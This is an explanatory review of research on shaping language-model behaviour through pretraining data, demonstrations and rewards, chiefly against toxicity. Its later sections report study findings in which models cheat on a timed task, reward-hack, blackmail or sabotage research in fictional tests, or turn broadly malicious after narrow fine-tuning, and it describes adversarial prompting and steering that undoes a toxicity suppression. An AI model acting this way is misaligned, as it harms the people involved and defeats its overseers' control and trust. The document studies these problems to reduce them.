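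- Unlikelihood training predicts the good sentences as usual and pushes down each token $x_{ij}$ of the bad ones. It maximises $\sum_{\text{good}} \ell_i + \alpha \sum_{\text{bad}} \sum_j \log(1 - p(x_{ij}))$.
- Reward-weighted regression maximises $\sum_i \ell_i\, e^{R(s_i)/\beta}$, so the model learns less from sentences with a low reward.
- Advantage-weighted regression replaces $R(s_i)$ in that weight with $R(s_i) - V_{ij}$, where $V_{ij}$ is the model's own forecast of the reward at token $j$.

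The two regression methods come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of actions and rewards. The experiment therefore compares prediction on labelled text with reward methods that use the same text and scores.

Conditional training relies on Detoxify's human labels to distinguish good sentences from bad ones, so it doesn't test prediction alone. It then gives the model a separate set of probabilities for each kind of text, which plain prediction lacks. Comparing these probabilities gives the likelihood ratio that otherwise requires two predictors trained on sorted text.

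### What the tags achieved

Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and scored them with Detoxify. The average toxicity was 0.0141 for plain prediction and 0.0011 for conditional training, about 13 times lower. They also measured how far each model's output distribution was from GPT-3's, as a rough test of general ability. In the toxicity experiments, conditional training was the best method by both measures, and its toxicity score was still falling when training ended.

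The two regression methods reduced toxicity only slightly and damaged general ability. The small reduction from reward-weighted regression follows from its objective. The best model under this objective gives each sentence a probability proportional to $q(s)\,e^{R(s)/\beta}$, where $q(s)$ is the sentence's share of the training text in that context. Reward training with a KL penalty has an optimum of the same form, but with the starting model in place of the training text. For toxicity, the researchers used $\beta = 1$, the best of the settings they tried. Because the reward varies by at most 1, the method divides the odds of a toxic sentence by at most $e$, about 2.7.

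Advantage-weighted regression has a different problem. In a flame war, the model already predicts a toxic sentence, so its reward forecast $V_{ij}$ is close to the actual reward. The difference between the two is then near zero and the weight is near 1, so the model learns from the abuse almost as much as it would in plain prediction.

Conditional training aims to exclude toxic text entirely. A perfect predictor given the good tag would write only sentences that qualify for that tag, and the researchers gave it to only about the safest 5% of sentences. The failure of the two regression methods therefore mainly shows that a strict yes-or-no label worked better than a mild weighting, and is weak evidence against rewards in general.

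The 13-fold improvement may be overstated, because Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the results. Conditional training learns any mistakes in the labels, though it doesn't search for a classifier's mistakes as reinforcement learning can. The samples were also somewhat less varied than those from plain prediction.

### Resistance to hostile prompts

To test the models, the researchers had InstructGPT write openings likely to lead to offensive endings. After each round, they showed it some of the openings that had worked best and asked for more. They ran ten rounds and repeated the procedure ten times for each model.

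Conditional training kept its advantage, with average toxicity up to ten times lower than plain prediction's. The worst openings drew replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96 from the plain model and 0.16 from the conditionally trained one. However, every model's scores were still rising at the tenth round, so a more persistent attacker would probably have pushed them higher.

The model trained with unlikelihood training resisted the attack best, scoring only 0.008 on its worst opening. But it also did very badly on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so part of its resistance may come from being a poor language model.

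The test may also underestimate conditional training. The researchers put the good tag before the hostile opening, but hostile sentences in the training text normally had the bad tag, so this arrangement almost never occurred there. Putting the good tag after the opening, just before the reply, would have matched the training text better.

### Labelling from the start or tuning afterwards

Korbak and colleagues also compared labelling from the start with tuning afterwards. They took plain models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the feedback methods for the rest. Neither group did as well as the model trained with tags throughout. The models with late feedback were also easier to prompt into producing toxic text.

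The researchers ran the same comparison on leaks of personal information, such as email addresses. The score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags in the second half and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. They conclude that learning good behaviour from the start is better than learning bad behaviour and trying to unlearn it.

That may be right, but a model that starts later also trains on less tagged text, so the experiment doesn't show whether such models did worse because their feedback came late or because they got less of it. A fairer test would give every model the same number of tagged tokens and vary only the timing.

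The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, the method most people mean when they talk about tuning afterwards. Korbak and colleagues tried it with a KL penalty but excluded it because their results were worse than those from supervised tuning. The comparison therefore shows that tagging beat their own attempts at tuning, but not that it would beat well-run RLHF.

### Labels in plain English

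In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested tags made of ordinary words. They split their training text into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. Their first method, MEDA, puts "toxicity: 0.5" before most passages that score at least 0.5 and "toxicity: 0.1" before half of those that score below 0.1. The second, INST, uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." Most passages get no label, either because their scores fall between 0.1 and 0.5 or because the researchers chose to leave them unlabelled.

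They compared these methods with filtering on four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters. When filtering, they replaced each toxic passage with a non-toxic one to keep the amount of text the same. They then measured the share of RealToxicityPrompts openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. On average, filtering reduced this share by 17%, MEDA by 54% and INST by 61%. INST kept its advantage on a model with 8.3 billion parameters, where it reduced the share by 70% and filtering reduced it by 20%.

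Nearly all of the benefit came from using the non-toxic label at generation. Without it, the reduction in toxicity was 43 percentage points smaller for MEDA and 54 points smaller for INST, so both reduced toxicity less than filtering did. This is expected from the matching argument, since a model that has learned two kinds of text will reproduce the mixture unless the prompt specifies one.

Finer labels were less effective. When the researchers labelled passages with their exact scores, such as 0.67, one of the smaller models became only 7% less likely to write something toxic, compared with 36% when they used the two fixed labels. Exact scores spread the same passages over many different labels, so the model has fewer examples to learn what each label means.

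### What filtering costs

Filtering is the simplest of these methods and needs no special prompt. Its main drawback is that the model learns less about the kind of text that is removed. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* measured this by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on the Pile after removing documents with a Perspective score above a threshold. The table shows the change relative to a model trained on the full dataset.

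| Threshold | Documents kept | Identifying toxicity | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.1% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | −0.9% | −9.2% |
| 0.7 | 90.8% | −1.0% | −18.1% |
| 0.5 | 80.7% | −1.6% | −26.7% |
| 0.3 | 60.1% | −2.7% | −31.1% |

Filtering reduced the models' toxic writing far more than their ability to identify toxicity. But the researchers tuned every model on labelled examples before testing whether it could identify toxicity, and this tuning may have made up for some of what filtering removed.

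The average reduction in toxic writing also overstates how much filtering helped with toxic openings. With the strictest filter, which removed two-fifths of the training documents, the toxicity measure for non-toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts fell from 44 to 31, but the measure for toxic openings fell only from 89 to 79. The model still usually continued toxic openings with toxic text.

A filter can also remove good writing. The most toxic part of the Pile was its books, which contain strong language and erotic scenes but are otherwise well edited. A separate classifier gave documents with high toxicity scores higher quality scores, on average, than the others. Filtering another collection, C4, at the strictest threshold lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%, although training on less text may explain part of the drop.

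The researchers also tried the opposite filter, removing the 8% of C4 documents with the lowest toxicity scores. The resulting model was the best at identifying toxicity on every dataset, 1.4% better on average than the model trained on the full collection, but its toxic writing increased by 16%. This trade-off could suit a moderation tool that never writes to users.

By contrast, Prabhumoye and colleagues found that their filtered models were 2.5% better than plain ones at detecting offensive and biased text. When they instead removed whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection got 8% worse, although only 2.5% of the documents were removed. They attribute their better result to keeping the amount of text constant. But a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation, because the opposite filter on C4 also removed text and still improved detection. A mild filter with replacement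 may do little harm to detection, while removing 40% of the documents probably does some.

### Rewriting harmful pages

A developer can rewrite harmful pages instead of deleting them, keeping the information but changing how it is presented. *Safety Pretraining* tested this on models with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers had GPT-4 models rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained cheaper classifiers to rate the rest. A language model rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 so that they explained the danger or the history. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the photograph to a child.

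The researchers turned pages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and gets a polite refusal with reasons. They then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a special marker for potentially unsafe content at a random 5% or so of the positions in harmful passages.

SafeBeam is a method of generating text that relies on the marker. At each step, it extends several candidate texts by one token and computes how likely the model is to produce the marker next. It discards the half of the candidates for which the marker is most likely, then continues with the most probable of the remaining texts. Unlike in ordinary generation, the model's ability to recognise harmful text directly affects what it writes.

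The table gives the share of harmful requests or openings that the models went along with.

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After more tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.4% |

The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from the last row. The researchers first tuned the models as assistants, with examples of refusals, and then tuned them again on harmless school mathematics problems. This second round undid most of the ordinary model's safety tuning and some of the safety-pretrained model's, but the safety-pretrained model had less unsafe behaviour to return to.

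SafeBeam accounts for almost half of the improvement. With normal generation, changing the text lowered the rate from 38.8% to 23.0%, which is useful but far from safe. The method also mostly concerns harmful content, so we can learn little from it about how often a model would be rude.

The researchers then added the changes to the text one at a time, again measuring after the mathematics tuning:

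- The raw text gave a rate of 38.8%.
- Training on only the safest pages raised it to 43.8%.
- Adding the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6%.
- Adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%.
- Adding the moral lessons lowered it to 23.0%.

The second result suggests that relying on filters is risky. The researchers suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text hasn't learned how to respond to it. This isn't conclusive, because the safest pages may also have been less varied. But in their larger experiment, Sam and colleagues also found that the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe.

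Timing mattered here too. The rate after mathematics training was about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only during tuning, and about 8% when it was in the pretraining text. But as in the work by Korbak and colleagues, the early marker also appeared in far more text.

### Penalising the tokens that teach toxicity

Classifiers label text by how it reads, but the passages that sound most toxic aren't necessarily the ones that make a model toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to try to find the passages that do. These functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a piece of text counted slightly more in training.

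They took the average gradient $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ for making toxic endings more likely, and the average gradient $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ for making harmless endings more likely. The score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(x_{ij}),$$

where $L(x_{ij})$ is the prediction loss on that token and $H$ describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. The score is high when learning to predict the token would make toxic endings more likely relative to harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless gradient removes common words such as "the", which help the model write any kind of text.

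Deleting the influential text achieved little. In a first test, with a simpler score for whole training examples, removing half of the data reduced toxicity by only about a third. So the researchers kept the text and reversed the loss on the set $T$ of the worst tokens and their neighbours, at most 2% of the total:

$$L = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j).$$

The first sum is ordinary prediction, and the second penalises the model for predicting toxic tokens well. This goes further than editing the text, because the loss no longer rewards accurate prediction on every token.

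The table shows results for Pythia-1B, which the researchers trained from scratch with four passes over a billion tokens. The first two columns give the share of RealToxicityPrompts prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, according to Detoxify and a classifier designed for implicit toxicity, respectively. RAD uses a reward model to change word probabilities as the language model generates text.

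| Method | Detoxify | Implicit-toxicity classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Toxicity filter | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.1 |
| RAD | 13.8% | 27.8% | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide cut toxicity ninefold when scored by Detoxify, but only 2.4-fold when scored by the other classifier. The toxic and harmless endings that the method learned from were also selected using Detoxify, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to how much toxicity is left. IF-Guide still did best on both classifiers, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

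The method worked about as well on models that had already finished ordinary pretraining, including one with 12 billion parameters. There it reduced the share of openings with toxic endings by a factor of 4 to 11 and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%. This weakens the case for starting early. A direct penalty apparently takes effect without the long training that tags may need.

Coalson and colleagues also argue that their models never learn toxic associations. When they read off the words that each layer of Pythia-1B favoured, toxic words never had an average probability above 0.004. In the DPO model, toxic words became likely in the middle layers, as in the plain model, and the two models differed only in the last three layers.

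Another of their tests suggests the opposite. They computed a toxicity direction for the IF-Guide model and subtracted a multiple of it from the last layer's activations, and the model then produced toxic text from every opening. They interpret the direction as one that suppresses toxicity. If so, the model must represent toxicity well enough for the suppression to be reversed, which is much like what critics say about DPO.

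### Documents about well-behaved AI

The most recent version of this view adds text about how AI systems behave. A base model tuned as an assistant has to predict what an AI assistant would do, and much writing about AI describes machines that deceive or attack their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens.

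The researchers had language models write millions of documents, including news articles, stories and research papers, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and either does the right thing or doesn't. They added documents about good choices to one model's training text and documents about bad choices to another's, making up about 1% of the text in each case. A third model got none of these documents, and a filter removed most discussion of AI from its training text.

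The test gave the model the role of an AI assistant, described situations to it, and offered two actions for each. One action was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own power or survival against the wishes of its developers or users. The extra documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, new situations |
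|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good examples | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to new situations and persisted after later training. After the same SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, which is another reason to doubt that labelling has to begin at the start.

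A model guessing between the two options would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the unchanged model's 45% doesn't show a strong preference for misbehaving. The rise to 51% with bad examples is also hard to distinguish from guessing. The fall to 9% is much better evidence of a change. But choosing between two written answers is closer to stating what a good AI would do than to doing it, and the test doesn't measure toxic language.

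After tuning, the model with extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the unchanged one. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be the same effect Li and colleagues found, where adding toxic text made toxicity easier to remove later.

### Does this solve alignment?

Dearnaley's 2025 essay *The Best Way to Align an LLM* makes the boldest claim for this approach. It argues that work by Korbak and colleagues and *Safety Pretraining* have basically solved inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goals its developers intended. On this view, only the ordinary work of assembling a good dataset remains.

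The argument starts from a difference between learning from rewards and learning from examples. In reinforcement learning, the model searches for outputs that score well, so it will find any that the scorer overrates. Training on prediction involves no such search. If 1% of the training examples are bad, a good predictor behaves badly about 1% of the time, but nothing pushes it to exploit that 1%. Developers can label good and bad behaviour in the text, then ask the model for the good kind.

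Dearnaley accepts that 99% isn't perfect and proposes combining several models that check each other. If three models each make a bad judgment 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But models trained on text labelled by the same classifier will tend to miss the same insults, and in the worst case voting wouldn't help.

One commenter objected that developers may need reinforcement learning to make models capable, even if they use another method to make them safe. An AI that could found an innovative company would have to do things that nobody has written down, so there would be no examples to label. Avoiding reinforcement learning would then mean not building such systems. Dearnaley replied that a developer could turn any reward into a good-or-bad label, apply it to a large set of attempts and train on those by prediction. This works only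 if somebody can produce the attempts, and the commenter's objection was that there would be no such examples.

Another commenter asked what happens when a model considers a plan unlike anything in either the tagged or the untagged text. Dearnaley proposed teaching the model to treat anything unfamiliar as harmful until proven otherwise. A third commenter doubted that an agent's values would stay fixed as it learned, even if they were right at the start. These objections matter less for toxicity, because the training text contains many insults and a chatbot rarely needs to be polite in a new way.

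For toxicity, a more immediate concern is that the models trained from scratch had only 124 million to 8.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The improvement from INST persisted at 8.3 billion, and Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity in PaLM 2, a large commercial model, by tagging only part of its pretraining data. These results are encouraging, but there doesn't appear to be a public test of tagging on a current model against the best available RLHF.

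Tagging also leaves the model with a way to produce toxic text. Korbak and colleagues' models tended to write toxic text when given the bad tag, and Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that their labels can elicit toxic text as easily as prevent it. A company that hosts a model can block a special tag, and one that releases the weights can delete the tag first, although someone could probably recover it with a little training. INST's labels are harder to block or delete because they are ordinary English words, which a developer can't remove from the vocabulary.

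Every version of this approach also inherits the mistakes of whatever labels the text. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 sentences are abusive, and a classifier gives the good tag to 2 of the abusive ones and 900 of the 980 civil ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will write abuse in 2 of every 902 sentences, or about 0.2%, under the good tag. Training on more text labelled by the same classifier can't lower that figure.

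Classifiers can also mistake civil text for toxic text, which affects people who have done nothing wrong. If a classifier fails to give the good tag to half of the civil sentences in one dialect, and a developer always generates with the good tag, that dialect will appear about half as often in the model's writing as it otherwise would. Toxicity classifiers have made this kind of mistake with African American English. A better predictor would reproduce the imbalance more accurately, so the developer has to correct the labels.

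## Whether demonstrations or rewards set a chat model's safety behaviour

Companies usually tune a chat model on demonstrations, then train it with rewards. The demonstration stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is still next-token prediction. If SFT already makes a chatbot polite and careful, then prediction on well-chosen text can produce most of the safety behaviour, and reward optimisation matters less than its defenders say. Their case is much stronger if the chatbot becomes safe only during reward training.

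A few demonstrations can make a chat model much safer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites Bianchi and colleagues (2023) for the rule of thumb that when about 5% of the SFT examples show a refusal, the tuned model usually responds safely to about 95% of "toxic prompts". These prompts are harmful requests rather than rude ones, and most studies that compare demonstrations with rewards also measure harmful content or misconduct.

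### Gemini without its reward training

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this question on two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team took both models after pretraining and trained them only on Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

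The comparison covered several kinds of behaviour:

- how often the models gave unsafe responses to harmful prompts, and how often they refused harmless prompts that looked harmful
- how often they chose the wrong action in a written dilemma, and how often they seemed to know it was a test
- how often they cheated when asked to improve an algorithm that a fixed script was timing
- how they responded to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users

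The SFT-only models and the production models had very similar results throughout, which the researchers hadn't expected. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour, but warned that the finding might not hold for other companies' models or for later versions of Gemini.

One reader of the post objected that Google may be bad at safety training with rewards, in which case the result describes Google's methods and not what rewards can do. The same reader compared Gemini to Sydney, Bing's erratic 2023 chatbot, and understood that Sydney had received some reinforcement learning but little safety training. Another reader replied that the writer Gwern had speculated that Sydney behaved so badly because it had received only supervised fine-tuning. People therefore cite Sydney as a warning against both methods, but neither reader seems to know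 how Microsoft trained it.

A third reader asked how the base models had scored before SFT. Some base models already refuse many harmful requests, especially with a suitable prompt, so without those scores we can't tell how much pretraining and SFT each contributed.

The experiment also removed the reward training but never the SFT. It shows that these Gemini models didn't need rewards to reach their safety scores, but a model trained with rewards alone might have reached them too.

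### Values set by SFT in smaller models

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found a similar pattern in four open base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3. They studied opinions rather than safety. Their 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", covered 11 topics, and each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers checked 100 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 92%.

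They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probabilities for the three stances, and measured how far training moved them:

$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(s) - v_{\text{before}}(s),$$

where $s$ is one of the stances. If a model's answers go from 30% neutral to 50% neutral, for example, $M_{\text{neutral}}$ is 0.20.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. The researchers used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration. On that topic, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral response by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.15. The models evidently copied their examples, since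 72% of the relevant WildChat responses were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard sets of human or AI preferences, using PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. For many topics and methods, the stances stayed close to where SFT had left them. But SimPO raised support by 0.18 on immigration and 0.27 on climate change, more than Alpaca's 0.15, so their description of the changes as minimal is a little too strong.

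The researchers suspected the data was the cause. In the standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected responses usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so they contain little information about which stance to take. To test this, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, then labelled one side as preferred.

With this data, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supporting responses were preferred. When the opposing responses were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO changed almost nothing in either direction, which the researchers attribute to its KL penalty. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

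Preference training can override SFT, but only if the pairs differ in the behaviour being trained and the penalty lets the model move far enough from its SFT version. The same should be true of toxicity. Pairs of equally civil answers can't teach a model to avoid insults, however many a developer collects. Lee and colleagues used pairs that differed in toxicity, and training on them with DPO made GPT-2 much less toxic.

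Preference training can also make a model less safe. Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, reports that the interpretability company Goodfire traced a decline in safety during Olmo's training to individual preference examples. A developer who tests only the SFT model could miss such a decline.

### Why rewards might leave earlier habits in place

A toy model in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) suggests how habits from SFT could survive a lot of reinforcement learning. The model chooses among a few possible replies. Reply $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, which determines its probability $\pi_i$, and earns a reward $r_i$. Training to raise the average reward $\bar r$ changes each score in proportion to

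$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question correctly and politely with probability 0.3, correctly and rudely with probability 0.1, and wrongly with probability 0.6. A grader that checks only the answer gives rewards of 1, 1 and 0, so the average reward is 0.4. Both correct replies receive 0.6 more than the average, so the polite reply's score rises in proportion to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the rude reply's in proportion to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. With a step size of 1, the polite reply goes from 3 times as likely as the rude one to about 3.4 times. More training widens the gap, although politeness does not affect the reward.

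A model that started out mostly rude would become ruder in the same way. With a KL penalty, by contrast, two equally rewarded replies keep their original relative probabilities at the optimum. In both cases, if the reward doesn't depend on politeness, a model that earlier learned to be mostly polite or mostly rude stays that way.

The result changes when one behaviour earns more reward than the other. Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can always pass by cheating, so honesty earns an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. If the model rarely cheats at first, it learns the honest method, but with enough further training it switches to cheating. Good demonstrations can therefore delay a behaviour that earns more reward, but in this example they can't prevent it.

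Geodesic doesn't claim that large language models behave like this. *RL's Razor* (2025) provides some related evidence. It found that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does, even when both reach the same accuracy on a new task, because reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model. If most of Gemini's reward training concerned tasks such as mathematics and code, this could explain why its safety behaviour barely changed. The explanation wouldn't apply to a reward for avoiding toxic language, because that training would target toxicity directly.

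### Where rewards did more than demonstrations

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared demonstrations with rewards on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. These models can be less safe than ordinary chat models of the same size. AttaQ is a set of adversarial questions in seven categories, including hate, violence and deception. On the deception questions, one reasoning model scored 0.35 and an ordinary model of the same size scored 0.91, where higher is safer. The written reasoning was often less safe than the final answer.

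The researchers fine-tuned two models on three existing sets of safe reasoning and answers. They also trained both models by reinforcement learning on prompts from one of those sets, STAR-1, using a separate reward model to score the responses. In the table below, AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests covering 314 kinds of risk, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA |
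|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5% |
| | SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5% |
| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% |
| | Rewards, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0% |
| | SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8% |
| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% |
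| | Rewards, STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% |

Reward training gave the best safety scores for both models. The effect of SFT depended heavily on the examples. Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B much less safe, while training on STAR-1 achieved most of the improvement that reward training did. SFT on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39, but raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started from a higher score, but the DeepSeek model overtook it. Jia and colleagues think STAR-1 helped the DeepSeek model more because the dataset's answers came from DeepSeek-R1, so they resemble what DeepSeek's smaller models already write.

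The advantage of rewards over the best demonstrations, only 0.02 to 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench, is harder to interpret. AIR-Bench counts refusals, and the comparison has no measure of how often the models refused harmless requests, so a model could gain points by becoming too cautious. The Gemini comparison did include such a measure.

The reward model had also learned from a large collection of preferences that the STAR-1 demonstrations didn't include, so part of the improvement could come from a better judge rather than from reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they only tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and didn't test targeted attacks.

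Even with these reservations, the study is a reason not to generalise from Gemini. SFT can account for most of a chat model's safety behaviour when its examples are good and suit the model, but a developer with poor or unsuitable examples may gain much more from a reward.

### Who wrote the demonstrations?

Language models now often write the demonstrations used to train other chat models. The models that write them have usually been trained with rewards. A chat model that imitates these demonstrations by next-token prediction may therefore pick up behaviour that rewards originally produced, without receiving any rewards itself.

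The Gemini team's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (Google DeepMind, 2026), found evidence for this kind of inheritance. The team studied three unwanted traits in Gemini models that had received only SFT. The models sometimes doubted that the year was 2026. They also expressed distress when a user kept telling them they were wrong, and blackmailed someone in a contrived story when they had the opportunity.

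Deleting the examples that show a trait is a surprisingly poor way to remove the trait. To find out why, the researchers took the base version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3. They kept the prompts fixed and changed the *teacher*, the model that writes the answers. The teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro in one version, and Kimi, GLM, or the two models that Olmo's developers had used in the others.

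The student doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on Gemini's answers, but these traits largely disappeared when it was trained on the other teachers' answers, with the same pretraining and prompts. Its distress, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one teacher's answer mentioned a date. The student doubted the date when they used Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest, but not when they swapped the two. However, when they dropped the 734 prompts and used Gemini's answers for the others, the student still doubted the date. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

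One explanation is that Gemini's other answers contain milder traces of the trait, which the student extends to new situations. Another is that the student learns to imitate the sort of assistant that would write all these answers, including traits that don't appear in them. The experiments don't establish which is right. Either way, replacing the answers that show the trait works better than deleting them, much as *Safety Pretraining* found that rewriting harmful pages worked better than removing them.

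"SFT alone" can therefore be a misleading description in the dispute about rewards. If reward training makes a teacher polite, SFT can pass some of that politeness to a student. Google DeepMind notes that a behaviour is easier to transfer to later models once a teacher has learned it, for instance by reinforcement learning. *Value Drifts* has the same complication because GPT-3.5, which wrote the WildChat responses, had been trained on human feedback.

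A fairer test of prediction would use demonstrations written by people. InstructGPT came closest, because OpenAI's contractors wrote many of its demonstrations. Training on the demonstrations alone reduced toxicity about as much as adding rewards did, or more. This is some evidence that a model can become less toxic without learning from another model trained with rewards. But the rewards were designed mainly for helpfulness, so this was a weak test of how well rewards can reduce toxicity.

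### The toxic persona

SFT and rewards may also work through the same features inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to give bad advice about a narrow subject made it misbehave on unrelated ones. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

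To find the cause, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important features to form during pretraining. They then ranked the features by how much more active they became after the bad fine-tuning and tested the top 1,000 by steering.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature made it answer like a cartoon villain, while steering the badly trained models away from it suppressed much of their misconduct. The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

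Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona. A grader's score contains far less information than a full written answer, so the model is very unlikely to have learned a whole villainous character from the scores. They suggest that the training used something the model already represented.

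This is good evidence that prediction teaches a model about toxic characters. It also suggests that demonstrations and rewards can both select among the characters a model learned in pretraining. If so, what the training favours may matter more than the loss it uses.

Under reinforcement learning, models without earlier safety training became more misaligned than models with it, but under SFT the earlier training made no meaningful difference. The researchers suspect this is because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so the model's starting behaviour matters more. That fits Geodesic's toy model, where the replies that are common at the start receive the largest updates.

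Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced misalignment to 0.5%. But Wang and colleagues counted malicious, illegal or unethical responses, not rudeness, so their results don't show how often the toxic persona makes a model insult people.

### Teaching the reasons

If training selects a character, demonstrations that reveal more of that character should work better than ones that show only the right action. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to achieve its goal. It did so 22% of the time.

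Researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation to misbehave in situations similar to the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples with an instruction to consider ethics carefully, and removed the instruction before training. The actions in these examples were no better than before, but the answers also explained the reasons for them, and the rate fell to about 3%.

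A dataset of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better still. With only 3 million tokens of this text, the rate fell to about 1%, as low as with 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. Training on it also improved the model's results on a broader audit. The most important step in making the dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

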